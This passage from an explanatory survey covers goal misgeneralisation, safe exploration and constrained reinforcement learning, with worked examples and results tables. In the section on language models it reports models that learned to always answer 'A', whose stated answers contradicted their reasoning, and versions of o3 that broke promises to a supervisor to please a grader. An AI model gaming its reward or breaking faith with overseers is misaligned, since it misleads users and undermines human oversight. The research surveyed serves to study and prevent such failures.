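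Moving the coin in a few training levels may not be enough to teach the agent to seek it. Suppose the coin is moved in 2% of levels and an agent that runs to the end misses it in half of them. Running to the end then earns 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 points on average, while seeking the coin earns 10. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and suppose training may stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no more than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent most of the failures.

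### Easier games, lower scores

Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar shortcuts in Atari games. They altered the games' memory to produce more than 224 variations of 33 games, most of them meant to be no harder than the originals. In one version of Freeway, a game about guiding a chicken across a busy road, all the cars stand still.

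The clearest example is Pong. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out the ball's height from its opponent's position, and earlier work had found that agents do rely on this. In the altered game, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This doesn't affect a player who watches the ball, but the agents' scores fell.

About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. Their scores rose on 13 of the games. The agents had trained on 200 million frames. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more. Agents that work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels handled colour changes well but did much worse on most gameplay changes.

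The researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail. Over a wider set of variations, IMPALA still scored above the level of expert human players on average. A lower score also doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. The Pong agent could no longer return the ball reliably, a loss of skill caused by relying on the wrong cue. Kangaroo comes closer to goal misgeneralisation. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to rescue her joey, but agents prioritise fighting the monkeys, which also earns points.

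### Which kind of variety helps

CoinRun's training levels varied widely in layout, enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end. In an example from Shah and colleagues, longer training games provided the kind of variety that was needed. Their agent collected apples in a grid world and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, learned to value shields. In 200-step games, it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced the world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

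Designers often don't know which situations they need to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find them automatically, using games in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese. In one game, the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. With training levels drawn at random, it learned this unless about 10% of them had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in their version of Keys and Chests, but only 1% in a game with cheese on a dish.

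Their remedy selects levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese has been moved. Choosing high-regret levels therefore gives the mouse more and more levels with moved cheese, without anyone having to identify the corner as the problem. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the underlying levels had moved cheese, and some worked with less.

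The simplest version can only repeat levels that have already appeared. If the cheese never moves, it has no level with moved cheese to repeat, though a version that edits levels can succeed if its edits can move the cheese. The program also needs a figure for the best possible score. In Keys and Chests it used the best score so far as an estimate, which was often too low, and one version did worse than random selection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. This assumption doesn't hold for Alice's robot, because its reward function has no penalty for lava and more practice on lava wouldn't help.

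An agent's own success can also change its environment. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time. Because it was still learning, it eventually began to chop sustainably, but in a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it drove them extinct. More varied early experience would have prevented this only if it had included a shortage of trees, which the agent was not yet skilled enough to cause.

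### Language models that always choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of the moved coin for language models. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The researchers then shuffled the answers. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly avoided this failure. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since some models that failed were bigger than some that did better.

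Some models could still do the maths. In one problem, a model correctly worked out that two drinks differed in price by $2, which was option D, but answered A. A second language model, acting as judge, found this mismatch in 66% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B. A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found it in 19%. The habit of answering A also spread to other subjects. When asked to choose a career, the worst-affected model picked killing people for money in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B.

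Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. Several recovered on the maths problems, but the model with the career question still chose killing in 70% of samples when that answer came first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in agents that learned to reach one object in a maze and later a different one. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second round of training. Varied training may therefore work less well when it is added later than when it is used from the start.

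Ordinary training can also produce such attractions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But a useless object resembling a key also affected its behaviour, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in the games described in its training text.

A harder case arises when a model learns to seek high scores from its grader, the program that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and a second copy on documents describing one that rewards honesty. Each copy then had to choose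 between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. For a late version, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

More varied training may not fix this. Moving the coin during training works because an agent that seeks the coin then earns more reward than one that doesn't. A model that aims for whatever its grader rewards gets full marks when the grader is right, and when the grader is wrong, it scores higher than a model that does what the designers intended. *Physics of RL*, using a toy mathematical model, suggests that variety could even make the problem worse, because this strategy works in every environment. The evidence that ordinary training produces such models is mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo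 3 and did not find it.

Varied training has also had good results. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial behaviour, and the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the training areas. But benchmarks also use graders, so a high score alone can't show whether a model has learned the intended behaviour or learned to recognise what graders reward.

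### Whether these systems have goals

An agent that runs to the right may not have an internal goal at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behaviour or from its internal states. On this view, when we say the CoinRun agent is pursuing the end of the level, we project a human way of explaining behaviour onto a network that maps images to button presses.

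Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals through behaviour. A system behaves consistently with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants to achieve it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little further training, but behaves consistently with a different goal.

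Describing an agent in this way is useful if it predicts what the agent will do next. Brown and Young tested 108 maze agents on pairs of objects, many of which the agents had never seen. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. These predictions were right about 90% of the time. The agents had only trained to reach one object at a time, so nothing in their training required such consistent preferences.

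Predictions like these still depend on which goals the observer considers. In the ordinary CoinRun levels, "run right" and "go to the wall" describe the agent's behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two goals by letting the agent pass through the final wall. The agent ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, even though a second network, trained alongside it to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall.

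## Exploring only where safety can be shown: a flying robot that tunes itself

Unlike the CoinRun agents, a robot that learns by flying may destroy itself with one bad setting. Some methods therefore let an agent try something new only if earlier measurements show that doing so is very probably safe.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the option with the highest score but tests only options that should score above a safety threshold. One application in the paper was electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can cause pain. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) then used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The controller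 is the program that turns sensor readings into flight commands.

### A prediction with error bars

To evaluate settings the robot has never tried, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The error bars run from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where β sets their width. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the scores of two settings are correlated, usually based on the distance between the settings.

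Suppose every setting starts with a predicted score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a perfectly accurate test of one setting gives a score of 1. For another setting whose score has a correlation of k with the first, the predicted score becomes k and the standard deviation becomes √(1 − k²). A close neighbour with k = 0.99 has a predicted score of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so with β = 2 its error bars run from 0.71 to 1.27. For a distant setting with k = 0.5, they run from −1.23 to 2.23. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the robot may try the close neighbour but not the distant setting.

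### Enlarging the safe set

SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that people already know to be safe. After each test it updates the error bars and enlarges the safe set, the collection of settings it may try. A new setting a′ joins the set if some setting a already in it satisfies

ℓ(a) − L · d(a, a′) ≥ h

Here ℓ(a) is the lower end of the error bar at a, d is the distance between the two settings, h is the safety threshold, and L is the steepest slope the score can have.

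Suppose the robot has a single dial, now at 0.40, where the lower bound on the score is 0.8. The threshold is 0.5 and the slope is at most 2. The score can fall by 0.3 before it reaches the threshold, and at the steepest slope this takes a dial change of 0.3/2 = 0.15. Every setting from 0.25 to 0.55 is therefore safe. If the robot tests 0.55 and finds a lower bound of 0.7 there, the safe set extends by another 0.2/2 = 0.10, to 0.65.

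SafeOpt chooses its next test from two groups of safe settings. Expanders are settings that would enlarge the safe set if their true score were at the top of their error bar. Maximisers are settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound found so far, so any of them might be the best. SafeOpt tests the setting in either group with the widest error bar.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every tested setting is safe and the algorithm eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. If the score drops below 0.5 between dial settings 0.7 and 0.8 and peaks at 0.9, the robot never finds the peak, because it would have to test unsafe settings or skip past them without evidence that the settings beyond are safe.

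### Thirty flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the position control of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 in one horizontal direction. The controller multiplied the distance from the target by one number and the velocity by another, then added the results to get the desired tilt angle. SafeOpt chose these two numbers, called gains. In each test the drone had to move to a target one metre away, and its score depended on its errors and control effort over five seconds.

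The search covered 10,000 combinations of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that would certainly cause a crash. Both gains started at −0.4, which was stable but performed poorly. An ordinary optimisation algorithm would have first tested 0.1 for both, where the uncertainty was greatest, and made the quadrotor unstable. SafeOpt first tried settings very close to the starting point, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the most promising region. In 30 experiments, it tested no setting below the safety threshold and found gains that brought the quadrotor to its target quickly and smoothly.

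This was the first use of the method on a real robot, but 30 safe tests don't show that failures are very rare. If one test in 20 were unsafe, a run of 30 safe tests would still happen about 21% of the time. The search was also small, with 100 possible values for each of two gains. With four gains, there would be 100 million combinations.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also changed the version of SafeOpt that Sui and colleagues had analysed, so the original safety theorem doesn't cover these flights. They dropped the slope bound because it was one more number to tune, and relied directly on the error bars. They also set β to 2, although the proof requires a value calculated from a formula.

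### What the guarantee needs to know

A fixed β can be dangerous. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes a simulation in which SafeOpt searched the same artificial function 10,000 times, starting from random safe settings. Calculating β with the formula requires an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is.

| How β was chosen | Runs with an unsafe test, out of 10,000 |
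|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with the norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the correct norm | 0 |

The safety threshold was only slightly below the function's average value, so unsafe settings were probably common, and the 29% failure rate can't be used to estimate how often real robots would fail. But the experiment does show that the guarantee depends on the norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to bound the norm from what they know about a machine. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) found that most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which they consider a useful form of caution even though it often invalidates the guarantee.

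Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant called LoSBO, which uses the Gaussian process only to choose promising tests. It decides which tests are safe from the measured score, the largest possible measurement error and the slope bound. In the dial example, a measured score of 0.9 with an error of at most 0.1 again gives a lower bound of 0.8 and a safe distance of 0.15. If the error limit and the slope bound are correct, no unsafe test can occur.

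A slope bound that is too low removes this protection. If the true slope can reach 3 instead of 2, the score 0.15 away from the tested setting may be as low as 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, well below the threshold. Engineers can sometimes get a bound from physics or a detailed simulation. Measuring the slope on the machine itself is circular, because they would need the bound to know which measurements are safe.

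A safe starting point is often easier to find, since manufacturers usually supply default settings that work. An agent without one needs another source of knowledge, such as a mentor.

SafeOpt also needs a score that reflects danger. Berkenkamp and colleagues used flight performance, reasoning that an unstable quadrotor normally performs much worse than a stable one. But this score misses some dangers. A controller that reaches its target quickly might also send the quadrotor past someone's face, and the algorithm would treat that setting as safe unless the designer had included distance from people in the score or in a separate constraint.

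### When a safe setting stops being safe

SafeOpt's safe set can only grow. This is reasonable if the machine never changes, but motors wear out and loads shift. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, a version whose safe set can also shrink. It requires a limit on how much any setting's score can change in one time step. The algorithm lowers its old bounds by this amount at every step, then subtracts it again as a margin for the next step.

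Suppose the score on the robot's dial can drift down by at most 0.06 per step. Right after the test that gave a lower bound of 0.8, the safe distance is (0.8 − 0.06 − 0.5)/2 = 0.12, compared with 0.15 in the original algorithm. Without further information, the safe distance shrinks as follows.

| Steps since the test | Lower bound | Safe distance around the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
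| 1 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | the setting itself no longer qualifies |

New tests can restore the bounds, so the robot must keep measuring just to retain the settings it already has. The original algorithm would continue to treat everything within 0.15 as safe.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every setting in the safe set meets the safety constraints at every step, provided that the limits on slope, drift and norm are correct. Their guarantee of finding a nearly optimal setting applies only once the changes stop. In a simulation of three gas compressors with changing demand, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's total regret was 74.9% higher.

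TVSafeOpt stops if the safe set becomes empty, but a quadrotor can't stop in midair. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) therefore gives it a backup controller. The algorithm compares each flight's score with the Gaussian process's prediction. If the difference is too large, it treats this as evidence that something has changed, discards the old data, returns to the backup controller and starts exploring again. It doesn't need a limit on how fast conditions change.

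The new algorithm was tested by suddenly weakening the part of the controller that keeps the quadrotor level. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed after the change in all 50 runs. On a real Crazyflie quadrotor, that version crashed in 2 of 10 runs, as did a version that stopped exploring after nine flights and kept its best setting. The new algorithm had no crashes. Ten runs is a small sample, though, and an algorithm with a 20% chance of crashing on each run would still have about an 11% chance of completing all ten.

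The algorithm detects a change only after a flight has gone differently than expected, so the quadrotor has to survive that flight with its old settings. Holzapfel and colleagues assume that it will, that the algorithm detects every change that matters, and that the backup controller is safe after all of these changes. A broken rotor could violate all three assumptions at once.

### Finding the way back on Mars

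After each test, the quadrotor can fly back to its starting position and try a different setting. A rover exploring unknown ground can't always go back and try again, because each move changes what it can do next. For example, driving into a crater may trap the rover even if it does no damage.

Standard exploration methods assume that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other, a property called ergodicity, but most physical machines would break before they had explored much. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. Krakovna and colleagues later built a penalty on a similar idea, but here it is a strict condition. Finding the best policy that meets it is NP-hard, which means no known fast method works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel's faster algorithm considers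 only some of the safe policies, so it may miss the best one. In tests that included a map of Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

This rule doesn't identify which ground is dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines it with SafeOpt's approach of using measurements to predict whether nearby ground is safe. The test used a map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, and the simulated rover started on fairly flat ground near a crater and a hill.

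| What the rover checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety of the ground and a way back | Explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| Safety of the ground only | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| A way back only | Treated every place as reachable, including unsafe ground |
| Nothing (random moves) | Eventually attempted an unsafe move |

The rover that made both checks went around the crater without entering it. It also stayed away from some safe ground near the edge, because it didn't have enough data to be confident that the ground was safe.

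A way back can also disappear while the agent is exploring. If loose sand covers the only safe track, a rover is trapped even if it obeyed the rule at every step. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) adds time to the Gaussian process, so predictions about the ground can change as measurements get older. By its theorem, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designer accepts.

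More recent work has not always kept the return rule. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) describes safe exploration where actions have partly random results, with experiments on real hardware. It does not apply the return rule in continuous spaces or to contact with unknown objects, leaving both to future work.

### Blocking actions with a formal model

Designers sometimes know the dangers well enough to write them down as rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a program called a shield that checks each action of a learning agent and blocks any that would break the rules. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then builds the shield from the rules and the model.

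Suppose a cleaning robot must never run out of power away from its charging dock, and each step uses one unit of battery. The robot is three steps from the dock and has four units left. If it takes another step away, it will be four steps from the dock with three units. It won't have broken the rule yet, but it will no longer be able to avoid breaking it, so the shield has to look ahead and block that step.

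The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so fairly simple rules can protect a complicated neural network. In most of the experiments, the agents also learned better with a shield. Unlike SafeOpt, a shield needs no safety measurements from the robot, since the model already specifies which actions are dangerous.

That model is also the method's main weakness. If somebody lays a thick carpet that makes each step take two units, the robot in the example needs six units to get back but has only four. The shield has blocked none of the steps that took it too far. A shield can handle a changing environment only if its model includes the possible changes or somebody updates the model in time.

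### Newer hardware and a fallback policy

Recent methods replace some of these assumptions with others that may be easier to meet. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tuned the controller of a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a rotating arm. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses the highest and lowest values among them as error bars. It ran for 20 iterations on the real pendulum without a safety violation, and its best setting performed much better than the initial one.

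This method needs no known norm or slope bound, and it can handle sudden jumps in the score if the random functions include them. But its guarantee assumes that the pendulum's true score function comes from the same probability distribution as the random ones. The designer chooses that distribution, so a poor choice can make the error bars too narrow.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends safe exploration from a few controller settings to complete policies. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious fallback policy, which can come from a simulator or existing data. Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of how much more harm would occur if the agent took that action and the fallback then took over. If this estimate plus the harm already done reaches a fixed budget, the fallback acts instead.

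Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the estimate for its next action is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the fallback takes control. The agent practises in a learned model of its environment. Each attempt ends as soon as the fallback would have to take control, which encourages the agent to find policies that do well without the fallback.

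Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than earlier methods on standard simulated tasks, and they also tested it on real hardware. SOOPER limits the expected total harm, so a single run can exceed the limit. The proof assumes a safe fallback and known limits on how irregular the robot's dynamics are, while the experiments used neural networks to model those dynamics. The proof also assumes the dynamics stay the same. If a motor wears out, the estimate of how much harm the fallback would do may be too low just when the agent needs it.

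## Learning under a limit on harm: simulated robots that lose their legs

SOOPER's budget for total harm belongs to an older framework, the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds two things to the ordinary model of an agent. One is a safety cost, which scores harm separately from the reward, and the other is a limit d on that cost. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

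maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected total reward and C(π) the expected total cost, usually with a discount factor γ. A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit.

As in SOOPER, the limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than the flying robot's certified safe sets. But the method works for neural networks with thousands of weights, and the agent doesn't need to prove anything about an action before trying it.

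### A fine that adjusts itself

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and an algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

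The Lagrangian method does this with a multiplier λ, which acts as the fine. The agent maximises R(π) − λ · C(π), and after each round of learning the algorithm sets

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

where α is the size of the adjustments. Overman and Bayati's rule for text adventures has nearly the same form.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels. If it takes a crowded corridor, it earns 10 points and bumps into one person, and if it takes the long way round, it earns 6 points and bumps into no one. The limit is an average of 0.1 bumps per delivery. If the fixed penalty per bump is below 4 points, the robot always uses the corridor, and if it is above 4, the robot never does. The best policy within the limit uses the corridor for one delivery in ten and averages 6.4 points, but no fixed penalty makes the robot prefer that mixture.

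With the Lagrangian method, λ starts at 0 and α is 1. Every round in the corridor exceeds the limit by 0.9, so λ rises to 0.9, 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 and then 4.5, when the robot switches to the long way. Every round without a bump then lowers λ by 0.1, until the robot returns to the corridor. In the long run the robot uses the corridor about once in ten rounds and meets the limit, but it bumps into somebody in each of its first five rounds.

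### Checking the limit at every update

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, not just the final one. Their algorithm, CPO, computes the multiplier from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the old one.

CPO first runs the current policy and uses the results to estimate its total cost and how small changes to the network's weights would affect reward and cost. It then considers only policies in a trust region, meaning those whose choices of action differ from the current policy's by at most δ. Within that region, it assumes that reward and cost change linearly with the weights, and picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no policy in the region qualifies, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only lowers the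 cost. Finally, it shortens the step if, judging from the data, the linear estimates were too optimistic.

Suppose the limit is 25, the current cost is 20, and the trust region allows the policy to move by up to 0.8 units in either direction. Each unit forward adds 3 points of reward and 10 of cost. CPO moves forward by 0.5, which uses up the remaining allowance of 5. If the current cost were 40, the policy would have to move back by 1.5 to meet the limit, which is more than the trust region allows, so CPO would move back by 0.8, reducing the cost to 32, and continue at the next update.

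Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one. This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted total of only 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with a strict guarantee, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

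In experiments, CPO kept simulated robots close to the limit during training. One task rewarded a four-legged robot, called an ant, for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower safe area. A Lagrangian method kept the ant within the limit until it learned to run properly. Violations then rose sharply because the multiplier was too low for a robot with that skill. Fixed penalties were worse. With a penalty of 1 the ant far exceeded the limit, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

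### Harm on the way to a safe policy

Two years later, a larger test reversed the ranking of the two methods. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used the 18 Safety Gym environments that have safety costs. In these, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among fragile vases, moving objects and dangerous areas. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over all 18 environments as percentages of the result for PPO, which ignores the cost. TRPO is a similar algorithm, which CPO extends.

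| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

CPO earned more reward but broke the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations, which mattered more in these harder tasks. They had also left out a part of the 2017 system that predicted unsafe states and counted them toward the limit in advance.

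The last two columns show why testing only the finished policy isn't enough. PPO with the Lagrangian method ended up almost within the limit, but during training it accumulated a quarter of the cost of an agent that ignored safety. The limit allowed some of that cost, but it is generous. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and could take 250,000 unsafe steps without exceeding it. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training. They point out that algorithms of this type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

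Later work has tried to keep the intermediate policies safe too. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, reshape CPO's trust region so that it contains only safe policies. This requires the current policy to be safe. When it isn't, the method switches to a cost-reducing recovery step, as *CSPO* (2026) explains. A change in the environment can make a safe policy unsafe even if the policy hasn't been updated. Ray and colleagues (2019) listed a related open problem, which is that an agent that moves to a new task with the same safety rules may forget how to obey them.

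### A cheetah with a missing leg

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, built three tests of this problem. The first uses HalfCheetah, a simulated robot with one front leg and one back leg. Its reward at each step is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and each step above 3.2096 metres per second counts as one unit of harm. The researchers change which legs the robot has every million steps: it runs intact, then without its back leg, intact, without its front leg, without its back leg, intact, without its front leg, and intact again. The controls for a missing leg stay in place but do nothing.

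The second test does the same to a four-legged ant, which loses both front legs or both back legs and has a speed limit of 2.6222 metres per second. In the third, a robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the three tasks, with two million steps for each. A mug of coffee stands between the arm and its target. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side adds 90 per step until the arm stands it up again or the episode ends.

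Coursey and colleagues set a demanding standard for a solution. While the agent learns to cope with its present condition, its policy must stay within the cost limit in that condition and in every earlier one. The policy must also earn almost as much reward in each earlier condition as the best policy the agent had found there. A robot that relearns how to run each time it gets its leg back doesn't meet this standard, even if it relearns quickly.

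Forgetting here is the drop in reward between the end of one period in a condition and the start of the next period in the same condition. Normalised forgetting divides this drop by the reward the agent had gained through learning, so that robots can be compared. If a robot improved from 0 to 2,000 points while intact and scores 1,500 when its leg returns, its normalised forgetting is 0.25.

### Protecting the weights that matter

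Neural networks forget because they store everything in the same weights. When the cheetah learns to hop without its back leg, the updates change weights that it also used for running on two legs, and the current reward does not penalize this.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds such an opposing force. At the end of each task, the algorithm saves the weights and estimates how important each one was. On later tasks it minimises

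L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the ordinary training loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θᵢ* its saved value. In this formula λ sets the strength of the protection and has nothing to do with the fine. The importance Fᵢ, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the probabilities of the actions the agent took. With λ = 10, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 2 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.02 if its importance is 0.1. The network therefore learns the new task mainly with weights that the old one didn't need. Each finished task adds another sum of this kind, so the network becomes stiffer over time.

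EWC protects whatever the agent learned, including dangerous habits. Coursey and colleagues propose two ways to make it safer. Safe EWC subtracts 5 times the cost from the reward, so that the behaviour it later protects is already fairly safe. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) instead changes the importance of the weights. When it calculates Fᵢ, it divides the contribution of each step by 1 plus that step's cost. A step over the speed limit counts half as much as one within it, and a step with the mug on its side counts 1/91 as much. This makes the weights behind unsafe behaviour easier to overwrite.

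The researchers compared these with plain PPO, PPO with ordinary EWC, CPO, two Lagrangian methods and experience replay. CPPO-PID, one of the Lagrangian methods, sets the penalty from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and any recent rise in harm, which should help it react to sudden changes. Experience replay mixed stored memories of earlier tasks into each update. Every result is an average over five random seeds.

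### Results for the running robots

Total cost in the table is the sum of the costs recorded during training, so it includes harm done while the robot was learning. It is an average per period in each condition.

| Algorithm | Cheetah: reward | Cost | Forgetting | Ant: reward | Cost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,078.8 | 7,368.4 | 0.242 | 3,282.1 | 9,181.0 | 0.022 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,036.6 | 6,422.6 | 0.242 | 3,645.3 | 11,061.7 | 0.008 |
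| CF-EWC | 2,067.1 | 6,293.5 | 0.221 | 3,739.7 | 11,208.5 | 0.006 |
| Experience replay | 504.9 | 666.7 | 0.173 | ran out of memory | | |
| CPO | 1,536.3 | 495.5 | 0.588 | 2,708.7 | 886.4 | 0.303 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 1,553.5 | 830.6 | 0.284 | 2,676.4 | 1,009.7 | 0.001 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,487.8 | 576.5 | 0.242 | 2,688.8 | 800.6 | 0.013 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631.3 | 393.1 | 0.180 | 2,689.9 | 312.4 | 0.051 |

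Plain PPO earned the most reward on the cheetah, mainly by breaking the speed limit. Nearly all of its cost came from the intact robot, because a robot with one leg seldom runs fast enough to exceed the limit. Any robot that runs slowly is safe in this test, so experience replay also had a low cost because its agent hardly learned to run.

CPO kept the cost low but forgot the most. When the cheetah lost its back leg again, CPO's score started an average of 2,078 points below where it had ended the time before. It typically finished these periods with about 1,657 points, so it must often have restarted below zero. This doesn't show that safety methods forget more in general, because CPPO-PID forgot no more than plain PPO on the cheetah, and CPO also differed from the other agents in its underlying algorithm, learning rate and network size.

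CF-EWC did not improve safety. It made unsafe behaviour easier to overwrite, but the robot still earned more reward for speeding, so it learned the same behaviour again.

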